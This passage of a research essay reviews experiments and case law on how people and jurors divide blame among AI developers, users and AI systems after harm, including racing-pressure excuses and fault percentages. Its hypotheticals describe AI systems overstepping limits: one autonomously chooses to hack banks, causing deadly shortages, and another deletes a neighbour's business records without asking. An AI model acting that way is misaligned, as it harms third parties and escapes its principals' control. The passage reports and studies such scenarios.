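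Participants also thought the human had more autonomy than the AI system, and this accounted for a little under half of the effect. However, the sliders only let participants divide responsibility between the two teammates, so they could not blame the bank or the company that made the AI system.

Nyilasy and colleagues left the source of the error open, whereas Henry stated in the story that the AI system decided to hack. That probably explains much of the difference between their results. When people don't know what the machine did, they seem to assume that the human was in charge. So in the first days after a catastrophe, before investigators have established what the AI system did, people may blame whoever was working with it.

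These findings don't follow one general rule. Carro and Lagnado mention two other studies from 2025. In one, on everyday collaboration, people held the AI system more responsible than the human. In the other, on mental health care, they held the two about equally responsible.

### A wrongdoer or a faulty product?

In the experiments on double violations, two faulty parts produced a different pattern from two dishonest people. People seem able to see an AI system as either a faulty product or a wrongdoer, and the description they read affects which view they take. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes earlier work in which people blamed a human-like robot for a failure more than a machine-like one. They also blamed a robot more when it acted autonomously, even when its autonomous behaviour had not contributed to the result.

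Some people resist seeing an AI system as a wrongdoer. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants judged an AI system that decides which patients get priority for medical care, and then explained their judgments. Their explanations suggested that those who saw the system as constrained by its programming blamed it less. Participants whose explanations mentioned the developer or user blamed the developer slightly more. Thinking of the system as something people made therefore seems to shift attention to its developer.

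Seeing an AI system as more of a wrongdoer doesn't necessarily lead people to blame its developer less. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that the result depends on how researchers ask. Joo made an AI system seem more like a person by giving it a name and a few hobbies. In one experiment, which used separate seven-point scales, this raised the AI system's rating for fault from 2.36 to 3.03. The company's rating didn't fall, and if anything rose slightly, from 5.63 to 6.04.

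In another experiment, 101 people divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties after an AI system showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Giving the system a personality raised its share from 5.8% to 10.2% and lowered the company's from 29.5% to 23.2%, though both changes only just passed Joo's lenient one-sided test. The shares of the programmer and the team managing the system did not fall. Still, the contrast with ratings makes sense, because a larger share for the AI system has to come out of another party's share, while a higher rating for it doesn't have to lower anyone else's. This matters for fault shares in court, and the section on jurors covers what happens when mock jurors can assign fault to an AI system.

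The AI system's share in Joo's experiments is much smaller than Carro and Lagnado's results would suggest. For the story in which the system chose the hacking, converting their three blame ratings into shares gives about 44% for the developer, 37% for the AI system and 19% for the user. This is a rough guide, because people may not divide blame in proportion to their ratings, but the form of the question can't explain the whole gap between 37% and 10%. Joo's participants also had more human parties to choose from, and the system in their story had shown unsuitable videos, which looks more like a malfunction than a plan, whereas Henry's AI system "took the initiative" and settled on a crime. The system is likely to attract more blame the more a real incident resembles Henry's story.

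Organisations sometimes encourage people to blame the machine. Joo describes how Stanford Medical Center gave only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians a place in the first round of Covid vaccinations, and its leaders attributed the oversight to a "very complex" algorithm. Protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks", and some held signs that read "We don't trust them". Joo sees this language as consistent with a media tendency to talk about AI software as if it were human. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) opens with the airline Lufthansa blaming its automated booking system, which it said had responded to a spike in demand.

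Joo's results suggest that this defence might work a little, but only if people have a fixed amount of blame to hand out. It also carries a risk for a developer that an airline or a hospital might avoid, because the developer built the machine it is blaming. In the story with the insufficient tests, the AI system chose the crime entirely by itself, but people still blamed the developer most.

People may also blame an AI system but expect someone else to pay for the harm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes work by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. Heavy blame for the system therefore wouldn't necessarily reduce what people expect its developer to pay.

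### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Philosophers worried about a "responsibility gap" well before psychologists ran these experiments. The concern is that a machine may cause harm for which nobody can properly be held responsible, because its developers could not fully predict or control what it would do and the machine itself isn't the sort of thing that can bear responsibility. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* traces this concern to Matthias and Sparrow, among others. Tort law, which covers compensation for harm, has a version of the same problem. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), it treats an AI system much as it treats a dog. The system can injure people, but only a legal person such as its owner, maker or user can be liable.

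Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held the developer causally responsible even when the AI system had chosen the crime. This is good evidence that the public would find people to blame. It doesn't show whether anyone would deserve the blame, which is what the philosophers were asking. The experiment is also a poor test of the responsibility gap, because both of its developers had plainly done something wrong. It didn't include a developer that ran every reasonable test and still missed the problem, which is the hard case for the theory.

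The opposite worry is that people will blame somebody too easily. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they only partly controlled fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) discusses Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. On that account, the main causes lay in how the pilots and the automation interacted, which no certification covered. Under the terms of its certification, the autopilot had not malfunctioned, which left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed. An AI developer whose system had passed every required test could make the same argument.

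Real crashes of automated cars fit the pattern. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. Rumours spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but Awad and Levine point out that further investigation found no evidence for this. Tesla emphasised at the time that customers had to take "control and responsibility", whereas Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus that year. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, a prosecutor cleared the company of criminal charges, and the press focused on the distracted backup driver.

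*Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of a chatbot that recommends the wrong medicine, where people blame the nurse whose job was to check its advice. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) argues that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue but often not the most culpable. That reasoning wouldn't apply to the customer in the running example, because no customer could pay for a financial collapse in several countries. The victims would have a strong reason to sue the developer instead.

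The experiments suggest that being the human closest to the machine is not enough to make someone a moral crumple zone. Henry was the closest human to the AI system, but he got the least blame of the three parties when the system chose to hack. The backup drivers got much more blame because their job was to watch the machine, and so did the bank employees, whose AI partner seemed to have little freedom. In the running example, the person most at risk of becoming a crumple zone may therefore be an employee whom the developer assigned to monitor the system and who failed to stop it, rather than the customer who asked for money. The results on shared control suggest that having such an employee could also reduce the blame on the system and the company, even if the company had given the employee an impossible job.

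## Do people excuse a developer who was under competitive pressure?

A developer that breaks its own rule by skipping safety tests to stay ahead of a rival can offer the excuse that every company in the industry does the same, or that a rival would have released an equally dangerous system anyway. When people judge causes, they seem to give little weight to common practice and only moderate weight to the fact that someone else would have acted instead.

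Carro and Lagnado did not compare their racing developer with one that released the same system without competitors, so their results can't show whether competitive pressure made people judge the developer less or more harshly. The evidence on this comes instead from experiments about pens, shipbuilding and cancelled vaccines.

### "Everybody does it"

Roxborough and Cumby (2009) changed the pen story so that the rule conflicted with common practice. In their version, as Icard and colleagues describe it, assistants are allowed to take pens but never do, while professors aren't allowed to but always do. Participants still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't, even though it was unheard of for an assistant to take a pen. By analogy, a broken safety policy should affect people's judgments more than an industry habit of breaking such policies.

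Common practice might still have a smaller effect. Roxborough and Cumby had expected the assistant to get a higher causal rating than in Knobe and Fraser's original study, where assistants took pens all the time. That didn't happen, but the professor's rating differed between the two studies, and Roxborough and Cumby concluded that common practice matters too. In *Two types of typicality* (2012), Sytsma, Livengood and Rose call this evidence unreliable. Nobody had planned the comparison, the students came from two countries, and one of the studies had only 18 participants.

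Sytsma and colleagues then ran the comparison within a single study of 151 people. Whether professors or assistants commonly took pens made no reliable difference to how participants rated either person as a cause. The researchers found the same when they removed the rule from the story (183 people) and in a larger experiment (760 people). They had predicted this, reasoning that "everybody was doing it" may explain why someone acted but doesn't make that person less responsible. Participants rated only causes, though, so the experiments don't show whether common practice reduces blame.

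A person's own habits did matter. Participants rated someone who usually took pens as more of a cause than someone who rarely did. In one experiment, they even rated a professor who broke the rule but seldom took pens as less of a cause than an assistant who took them habitually and with permission. Habit still raised the ratings when Sytsma and colleagues rewrote the story so that participants couldn't assume the habitual taker had gone back for more pens before the receptionist ran out.

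This is the opposite of what Kirfel and Lagnado found with the two coffee machines, where people rated the occasional user as more of a cause. Sytsma and colleagues suggest that a reckless habit, such as jaywalking every day, makes a person more responsible because it makes an eventual accident more likely. Cutting corners on safety seems more like jaywalking than using a coffee machine. If so, a developer that had rushed its last three releases would not reduce its blame by saying that it always worked this way.

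### "A rival would have done it"

Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 argued that if Britain stopped supplying arms, somebody else would supply them. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) cite these arguments and test how far such reasoning affects what people do. Their participants traded for money, and each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In a market where any single trader could supply everyone, so refusing to trade saved no vaccines, 83% of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. The share was 16% in a market where each person could trade once, and 32% where each could trade three times.

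People acted on the excuse without fully believing it. On average, participants judged trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, including the one where nearly everyone did it. Participants did excuse competition a little, since they were slightly more lenient towards trading in any of the markets than towards the same choice outside a market. A developer's staff might likewise feel that holding back is pointless and still think that what they are doing is wrong.

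An earlier and more famous experiment is weaker evidence that competition makes people act less morally. Falk and Szech (2013) found that 45.9% of people would have a mouse killed for €10 when deciding alone, compared with 75.9% in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main result but traced it to people in the market making the decision repeatedly.

These experiments show how people behave when they are replaceable, while Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, tested how people judge someone else who is replaceable. In their scenario, a village needs a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor to build a ship. Participants saw which three villagers had helped and how many others of each trade could have stepped in, then rated each helper's responsibility for the ship from 0 to 100. Each of the study's three experiments had 100 participants, half of whom judged gears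 in a machine instead of people.

In Wu and Gerstenberg's model, people hold a helper less responsible the more likely it is that somebody could have filled the gap. If each possible replacement would have agreed with probability p₁, p₂ and so on, then

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If one replacement would agree 75% of the time, replaceability is 0.75. Adding a second who is equally likely to agree raises it to 0.94, and a third raises it to 0.98. If this applies to AI developers, one serious rival provides most of the excuse, and additional rivals add little.

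The ratings followed this pattern for both people and gears. In the second experiment, a craftsperson averaged 63.3 when four replacements were likely to be free and 69.5 when all four were busy. In the model that Wu and Gerstenberg fitted to the ratings, a craftsperson's rating falls from about 88 if they are irreplaceable to about 60 if they are certain to be replaced in the first experiment, and from about 77 to 64 in the second. These figures suggest that a developer would keep at least two thirds of its responsibility even if a rival was certain to release. Some people may not accept the excuse at all. Of the 50 who judged craftspeople in the first experiment, 18 gave answers that better fitted a model in which replacements don't matter.

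However, the ship was always a success. Wu and Gerstenberg predict the same pattern for bad outcomes, but people treat credit and blame differently. In a later experiment in *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents*, participants blamed people who carried out someone else's decision when it turned out badly, but didn't praise them when the same action turned out well. Being replaceable might therefore reduce a helper's credit more than a wrongdoer's blame.

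The excuse also depends on who people imagine in the developer's place. The catastrophe still happens if they imagine the actual rival, which would have skipped the same tests, but not if they imagine a reasonable company. Wu and Gerstenberg point out that the law sometimes asks jurors to make the second comparison, with a "reasonable person" in the defendant's position. People may also imagine no replacement and ask what would have happened if the developer had run its tests. For the excuse to work, the developer's lawyers would have to keep attention on the rival.

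### When several developers release at once

In the cases so far, the rival was ready to release a dangerous system but had not done so. If several developers do release dangerous systems, people's judgment of each one depends on how close it came to deciding the outcome.

Wu and Gerstenberg illustrate this with a committee of eleven. If a policy passes by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters is pivotal, meaning the policy would have failed if that person had voted the other way. If it passes by 10 to 1, a supporter would have been pivotal only if four other supporters had switched. In 2004, Chockler and Halpern proposed measuring each person's responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other people who would have had to act differently for that person to be pivotal. Each supporter scores 1 in the 6–5 vote and 1/5 in the 10–1 vote.

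Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) found that people hold someone more responsible the closer that person's action was to being pivotal. How critical a contribution seemed beforehand also mattered. Each member of a team seems critical when the task needs all of them, but not when any one of them could do it.

Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility gives a score of 1 to a developer whose release was needed for the catastrophe. If three developers released at the same moment and any one release was enough to cause it, each scores 1/3. But the scores don't have to add up to 1. Lagnado and his colleagues also allow that several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome.

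Abnormal deflation (the lower causal rating that a norm-breaker gets when either cause was enough) leads to a stranger prediction, which nobody has tested on AI developers. With the same illustrative probabilities as before (30% for abnormal conduct and 80% for normal), the necessity and sufficiency model gives these causal strengths for a racing developer:

| Situation | People see racing as abnormal | People see racing as normal |
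| --- | --- | --- |
| One developer releases a system that then misbehaves | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Two developers release at once, and either release is enough | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Persuading the public that every developer races would therefore make a lone developer look like less of a cause, but make one of several look like more of a cause. Neither shift would happen if, as Sytsma and colleagues found, common practice doesn't change causal ratings. The second shift is also less certain because researchers have had less success replicating abnormal deflation than abnormal inflation. Both predictions are about causal ratings, not blame.

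### Does the public already object to racing?

Much depends on whether people think racing breaks a rule. If they do, abnormal inflation should make the developer look like more of a cause, and the excuse about rivals may lose force. The working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reported that people didn't use the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" where a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Where no norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do so instead. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) conclude more cautiously that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

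The excuse might also weaken the norm. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, asked 2,369 people in Germany to choose between cheap products and more expensive ones with lower carbon emissions, such as a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. Telling people that someone else might take the plane seat raised the share who chose to fly by 5.5 percentage points. The same kind of excuse made ordinary T-shirts and imported apples seem more socially acceptable, by about 0.2 on a scale from −2 to 2. But neutral facts about the products alone raised their acceptability by about 0.14, and the excuse didn't reliably make flying seem more acceptable. These preliminary results suggest that the excuse changes what people do more than what they approve of.

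In polls, most Americans say AI is advancing too quickly. In a Pew Research Center survey of US adults on 17–23 February 2026, 63% said so, while 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% weren't sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) note in *Americans and AI 2026* that even younger adults tend to view the pace negatively. In a YouGov (2026) poll from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats, 59% of Independents and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

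In a similar poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Opinion seems to have changed little since February, though the answer options were worded differently in the two polls, and Pew's also included an option for people who weren't sure.

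These questions don't measure whether people think a company does wrong by keeping up with its rivals. People can think that house prices are rising too fast without condemning anyone who sells at the going rate. A slight majority said in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected. So the pace strikes many people as unusual, but that doesn't mean they think it breaks a rule.

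Labow's summary of an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. About half said that promoting technological innovation was extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said this about competing with China. Participants rated these aims separately, so the figures don't show which they would give up. Still, the need to compete is the usual reason for hurrying, and far fewer people consider it important than consider human control important. Some people would sympathise with a developer that cited competition with China, but probably only a minority.

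The public therefore seems to strongly prefer slower development, but there is little evidence of a settled norm against racing itself. There is better evidence of a norm against releasing a dangerous system without proper tests. Carro and Lagnado's participants put heavy blame on a developer that did this, and the developer in the running example also broke its own policy. The predictions about broken norms should therefore apply when a developer skips required tests to release sooner. They are much less certain for a developer that ran every test and released its system as early as the rules allowed. People may disagree about whether that developer did anything wrong, and the argument that a rival would have released anyway should have more effect.

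### The developers' case for staying in the race

The best defence of racing is that if a careful developer dropped out, a less careful one would take the lead and make a catastrophe more likely. This goes further than "someone else would have done it", because it implies that staying in the race is the responsible choice. On this view, the proper remedy is a rule that slows everyone down together.

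A developer can consistently call for a slowdown while continuing to build, just as someone who wants higher taxes isn't a hypocrite for paying only what the law currently requires. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump resists one because he fears China would gain an advantage. Developers also can't count on the government to act well, and Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

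However, the argument supports staying in the race more than it supports skipping tests. A developer that claims to be the careful one has to explain why it behaved like the others. It could reply that it would have lost the lead if it had delayed by a month, but then it would need to show that its untested system was safer than whatever the rival would have released.

The belief that rivals will race anyway can also help cause the race. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' additional experiments, traders who were led to believe that more of the others were trading became more active themselves. If developers respond to each other in the same way, each can use the others' haste to excuse its own. A developer that started the race would have a weaker claim to this excuse than one that joined late.

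The developer's public warnings about the dangers of racing could count against it too. They might show good faith, but they would also show that the developer understood the risk, and knowing the risk counted heavily against the doctor who prescribed the new drug.

The motive people attribute to the developer may matter as much as the logic of its argument. People blamed Alicke's speeding driver less when he was hiding a present than when he was hiding cocaine. They might likewise blame a developer less if it raced to keep a reckless company from winning than if it raced for profit. But the developer would be asking people to believe it was the safer choice just after its own system had caused the catastrophe.

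## How do jurors turn these judgments into shares of fault?

When a developer offers these excuses in an American court, jurors have to answer a few set questions about each party and then divide the fault into percentages that add up to 100. The AI system gets no percentage because it isn't a legal person, so jurors who blame it have to assign that blame elsewhere.

### What jurors have to decide

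Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant had a duty of care and breached it, that there was harm to compensate, and that the breach was a factual cause of that harm and closely enough linked to it to meet the legal standard. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned the questions of breach and causation into three tests, which they taught to mock jurors (people who judge an invented case for research). In their example, a surgeon doesn't wash his hands, and his patient then dies of an infection.

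- Lack of care: someone taking reasonable care would not have acted this way. A careful surgeon washes his hands.
- The but-for test: without the act, the harm would probably not have happened.
- Foreseeability: if someone else did the same thing in slightly different circumstances, a reasonable observer could expect similar harm.

Conduct counts as legal fault only if it passes all three tests. In a practice question, a retired man loses $100,000 of benefits to identity theft. Living to retirement age passes only the but-for test. Cheating his sister out of an inheritance shows a lack of care but has no connection to the theft. Posting his Social Security number online is a fault because it passes all three tests.

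In the running example, the developer's failure to run tests clearly meets the first two criteria. Its lawyers would dispute foreseeability, and much would depend on how they described the harm. Anyone could foresee that an untested system might do something dangerous, but fewer people would have predicted bank robberies that stop payments across several countries. Foreseeability depends on what reasonable observers could foresee, not what the developer knew, so pleading ignorance should help less here than it does with causal ratings. The customer who asked the system to make money probably meets only the but-for criterion and should get no share of the fault.

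Lawyers traditionally call a cause that is close enough to the harm a "proximate cause", and verdict forms often use that term. Once jurors have decided which parties were at fault, they assign each a percentage of the fault.

Unlike causal ratings, these percentages have a fixed total. A juror who assigns more fault to the developer has to assign less to someone else, even if their opinion of that party hasn't changed. Percentages also don't show how bad the conduct was. Two equally blamed parties get 50% each, whether the juror strongly condemns both or thinks both were only slightly careless.

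The percentages then determine who pays, under rules that differ between states. Suppose the loss is $100,000. Under comparative negligence, the court deducts the victim's own share, so a victim with 10% of the fault can recover $90,000. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole recoverable amount from any defendant who was at fault, even one with 1% of the fault. The choice of rule would matter a great deal after an AI catastrophe if the customer couldn't pay, because under proportionate liability the victims would never receive the share that jurors assigned to the customer.

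### Do courts pick out causes as ordinary people do?

The developer could be cleared before jurors assign any percentages if someone else's act is found to have superseded the developer's. Knobe and Shapiro argue that courts decide this much as people ordinarily judge causes. When the harm required both acts, they expect the later act to supersede the defendant's only if it was more abnormal than the defendant's. They checked this against the cases in *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, a standard treatise that treats proximate cause as another name for responsibility. Using a book with a rival theory made it harder for them to pick cases that suited their own.

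Many of the cases fit Knobe and Shapiro's explanation. In *Thompson v. Fox* (1937), a driver carelessly broke someone's hip and a doctor allegedly treated it carelessly, but the court held that the doctor's negligence did not supersede the driver's. In *Purchase v. Seelye* (1918), a surgeon confused an injured railway worker with another patient and operated on the wrong side of his groin, and the court held that this error did supersede the railway's negligence. They argue that the rulings differ because the doctor in *Thompson* behaved no worse than the driver, whereas the surgeon behaved much worse than the railway.

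Prosser and Keeton rely on foreseeability instead, but it doesn't explain some cases. Courts have held defendants liable when an unforeseeable wind blew down a ladder left in the street, but not for carelessly digging a hole in a pavement when someone deliberately pushed the victim into it. The push was also unforeseeable but, unlike the wind, it was wrong.

This pattern might let a racing developer escape blame, because robbing banks is worse than careless testing, but Knobe and Shapiro identify an exception for defendants who had a duty to protect against the very kind of wrong that followed. A hotel that left its safe unlocked was liable when a burglar took a guest's jewellery, and in *Hines v. Garrett* (1921) a railway was liable after it put an eighteen-year-old passenger off at night half a mile from her station and two men raped her. Knobe and Shapiro suspect that ordinary people make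 the same exception, since anyone thinking about an unlocked safe will readily imagine a thief, though they knew of no study that had tested this.

Safety tests are a similar precaution because they are largely meant to catch misconduct by the system, so the developer that skipped them looks more like the hotel than like the person who dug the hole. A court might also treat the system's conduct as a failure of the developer's product rather than as somebody else's act.

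In disjunctive cases, the law mostly departs from the pattern in causal ratings. When two speeding motorcyclists passed on either side of a horse and frightened it, the court in *Corey v. Havener* (1902) held both liable, although either one alone might have been enough to frighten it. Cases are harder when only one of the causes was wrongful. In *Cook v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Saint Marie Railway Co.* (1898), the railway carelessly started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin, and the court did not hold the railway liable. Knobe and Shapiro see this as a legal counterpart of abnormal deflation.

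But *Cook* is a minority position in American law. Most courts allow a jury to hold the wrongdoer liable if its negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. So if two developers released dangerous systems at once and only one had skipped its tests, the careless developer would have trouble avoiding liability by arguing that the careful developer's system would have caused the catastrophe anyway.

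All these cases are evidence about judges more than jurors. Knobe and Shapiro also had to decide for themselves how abnormal each act was, which makes it easier to fit their theory to the rulings. In *Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928), a shopkeeper illegally sold an air rifle to a thirteen-year-old, whose mother hid it badly. Six months later, a shot from it blinded a seven-year-old in one eye. The court held the shopkeeper liable, but in similar cases, such as *Carter v. Towne*, courts cleared the seller because the relatives had been careless. Knobe and Shapiro say that the outcome depends on who behaved worse in each case, which is plausible but hard to check without an independent measure of how badly each person behaved.

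### Does the ordinary concept of cause belong in court?

Anthony Sebok, who reviewed Knobe and Shapiro's article for Jotwell in 2021, objects that lawyers already have a better rule. Under the risk rule, a defendant is liable only for harm that comes from the risks that made its conduct careless. Suppose an adult hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks someone's toe. Giving a child a gun is careless because the child might shoot someone, so the adult isn't liable for the broken toe. Comparing how abnormal the two acts were doesn't produce this answer, because it isn't abnormal for a child to drop something heavy.

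The risk rule would probably count against the developer. Skipping the tests was careless because the system might do something dangerous, such as robbing banks. The deaths in the shortages that followed are further from the original risk, and lawyers could argue at length about whether the rule covers them.

Sebok adds that superseding causes matter less than they used to. One reason is that courts can now compare the parties' fault, so jurors who think someone else behaved worse can reduce a defendant's share instead of clearing the defendant. This brings the law closer to the experimental results, in which another party's wrongdoing lowers a causal rating but rarely reduces it to near zero.

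*Some Doubts about Folk Jurisprudence* raises a different objection, that the meaning of a legal concept doesn't depend on how the public understands it. This may well be right about what the law means, but it explains little about what jurors do, because they are drawn from the public and courts often tell them to use common sense. The US Supreme Court also relied on "the common understanding of causation" in *Burrage v. United States*.

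Güver and Kneer (2023), in *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*, accept that courts rely on the ordinary concept of causation but doubt that they should. They gave 220 people versions of the story in which Mark, on rollerblades, hits Lauren after a cat startles her. Compared with a version without any rule, Mark's causal rating was 1.50 standard deviations higher when the path was closed to rollerbladers, 0.65 higher when he broke a helmet rule, and 0.78 higher when he broke a rule requiring rollerbladers to wear a grey T-shirt.

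The T-shirt result makes some sense, because the story says Mark wasn't allowed on the path without the right shirt. Some participants may have reasoned that he shouldn't have been there. But Güver and Kneer's later experiment with the missing green cap produced a similar result without this complication. A lawyer for the victims would therefore have good reason to mention every rule the developer had broken, and the developer's lawyer to ask the judge to exclude the irrelevant ones.

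### Where the blame for the AI system goes

Real verdicts can't show how much jurors blame an AI system, since nobody asks them to give it a share. Nguyen and colleagues therefore asked 199 Americans to divide the fault twice, once with the AI system on the list and once without it. Each participant judged two of four stories, in which the victim loses $100,000 and sues both the person who used the system and the company that built and deployed it (the deployer):

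- Fake kidnapping: a fan clones an influencer's voice, using an AI system for one recording and older software for the rest, and posts the recordings online. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom without calling her.
- Weight-loss plan: a man with a kidney condition follows an AI-written diet and a friend's advice to fast. He ignores the system's warning to see a doctor first, and the fasting damages his kidneys.
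- Leaked manuscript: an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system. The deployer trains the system on it, other users get it to reproduce long excerpts, and the publisher cancels the book.
- Data loss: a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. It deletes a neighbour's business records from their shared server without asking anyone.

In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the percentages would translate into money and could revise them once more.

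Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both stories, 36% gave the AI system some fault in at least one. Participants assigned it fault in roughly 40% of answers about the leaked manuscript, 37% about the lost data, 16% about the fake kidnapping and 10% about the weight-loss plan. This makes sense, because the system clearly contributed to the harm only in the first two. One participant gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Others gave it a share but saw it as under the deployer's control.

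In Nguyen and colleagues' study, participants who thought that AI systems could plan or feel were at most slightly more inclined to assign fault to an AI system. This is compatible with Joo's results, because Joo varied how human the system in the story seemed, while Nguyen and colleagues asked participants about the AI systems they used every day.

Three participants gave identical answers about the leaked manuscript in the first phase but then treated the system's 15% differently. The last column shows what the deployer would pay under proportionate liability.

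| Answer | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system | Deployer pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| One participant, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $55,000 |
| Another, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $47,000 |
| The third, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $30,000 |

The first of these participants moved the whole 15% to the deployer. The next divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. Those shares add up to 85, so dividing each by 0.85 brings the total back to 100, and 10, 40 and 35 become roughly 12, 47 and 41. The last participant reduced the deployer's share and increased the victim's and the user's.

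Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the system's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Measured against the idea that the deployer should absorb everything, there was leakage in 71 of the 97 answers that had given the system some fault, or 73%. In 23 of these the fault went only to the victim, in 31 only to the user, and in 17 to both. But most of this leakage was no more than proportional rescaling. Measured against proportional shares, there was leakage in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. (Two participants had given the system 100%, which left nothing to rescale.)

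The higher figure matters for who pays, but the lower one is better evidence that some people actively shift blame away from the company. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some participants may have changed their answers just from thinking again. Every participant learned that the system couldn't bear fault, and no group simply answered the same question twice. Some participants shifted blame toward the company instead. One wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

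Carro and Lagnado's blame ratings imply shares of about 44% for the developer, 37% for the AI system and 19% for the user, which we can use as rough figures for the running example. If jurors passed the system's whole share to the developer, the developer would have about 80% of the fault. If they instead rescaled the other two shares to total 100%, the developer would have about 70% and the customer about 30%. A 30% share is strange for someone who only asked for money, and jurors who applied the three tests strictly would avoid it by assigning the customer no fault from the start.

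Courts can also assign the system's share without leaving it to jurors. When an employee injures someone at work, courts generally add the employee's share of fault to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. If courts treated an AI system like an employee, the developer would bear the system's share as well as its own. Without such a rule, judges are more likely to rescale the other parties' shares, as American courts usually do when a party can't pay.

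Nguyen and colleagues also asked participants whether each party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the one judged to have more of this duty and ability received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. Randomly shuffling the shares would have given 58%. This result bears on racing because a developer whose own policy required tests that would have caught the problem had both the duty and the ability to prevent the harm.

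The experiment resembles an AI catastrophe only loosely. The losses were modest, nobody died from the system's conduct, and no deployer cut corners to beat a rival. All four stories included careless victims, who were an obvious target for blame instead of the company. Jurors could not blame people who died in shortages after a bank robbery in the same way, and any blame shifted away from the company would more likely go to the customer. The participants also had at least a bachelor's degree and decided alone, without hearing lawyers or arguing with other jurors.

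### Do jurors adjust the percentages to control who pays?

Under some liability rules, a small change in a party's share of fault can make a large difference to what that party pays or receives. In states with contributory negligence, a victim with even 1% of the fault gets nothing, so a juror who wants to help the victim has a reason to assign zero even if they believe the share is 1%. Other states bar victims from compensation only at 50% or 51%, and some apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with most of the fault.

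Eli Best and John Donohue found signs of such adjustment in a 2012 study of real verdicts. Some states bar compensation for victims who bear more than 50% of the fault. Juries in those states were less likely to assign victims a share above 50% than juries in states without a bar. But states differ in many other ways, so the rule may not be the reason.

In their third phase, Nguyen and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to learn either rules without a cliff or one of four rules with a cliff. All participants saw a calculator that updated the payments as they entered percentages. Learning a rule with a cliff increased the proportion of answers on the side that helped the victim by 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points, depending on the rule, but none of these four effects was clearly distinguishable from chance. With the four rules combined, the increase was 3.9 points, with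 a plausible range of 0.3 to 7.6.

People moved across a cliff in only 10 of 258 answers under the rules with a cliff, compared with 3 of 131 under the others. Those who crossed and explained why talked about the facts and never mentioned the money. One raised the deployer's share for the leaked manuscript from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which the deployer could have to pay for everyone, and explained that the deployer might have assured the user that the data would be safe, which wasn't in the story. Another reduced the victim's share for the lost data from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve his compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

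So most jurors probably wouldn't invent fault to make a rich developer pay, at least when the loss is $100,000. But the experiment was a weak test of some rules. For contributory negligence, only 23% of answers started with a victim's share small enough to tempt a juror to reduce it to zero. Participants also didn't know which parties could pay, whereas jurors in the running example would realize without being told that the customer couldn't compensate several countries.

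### Hindsight, severe harm and corporate defendants

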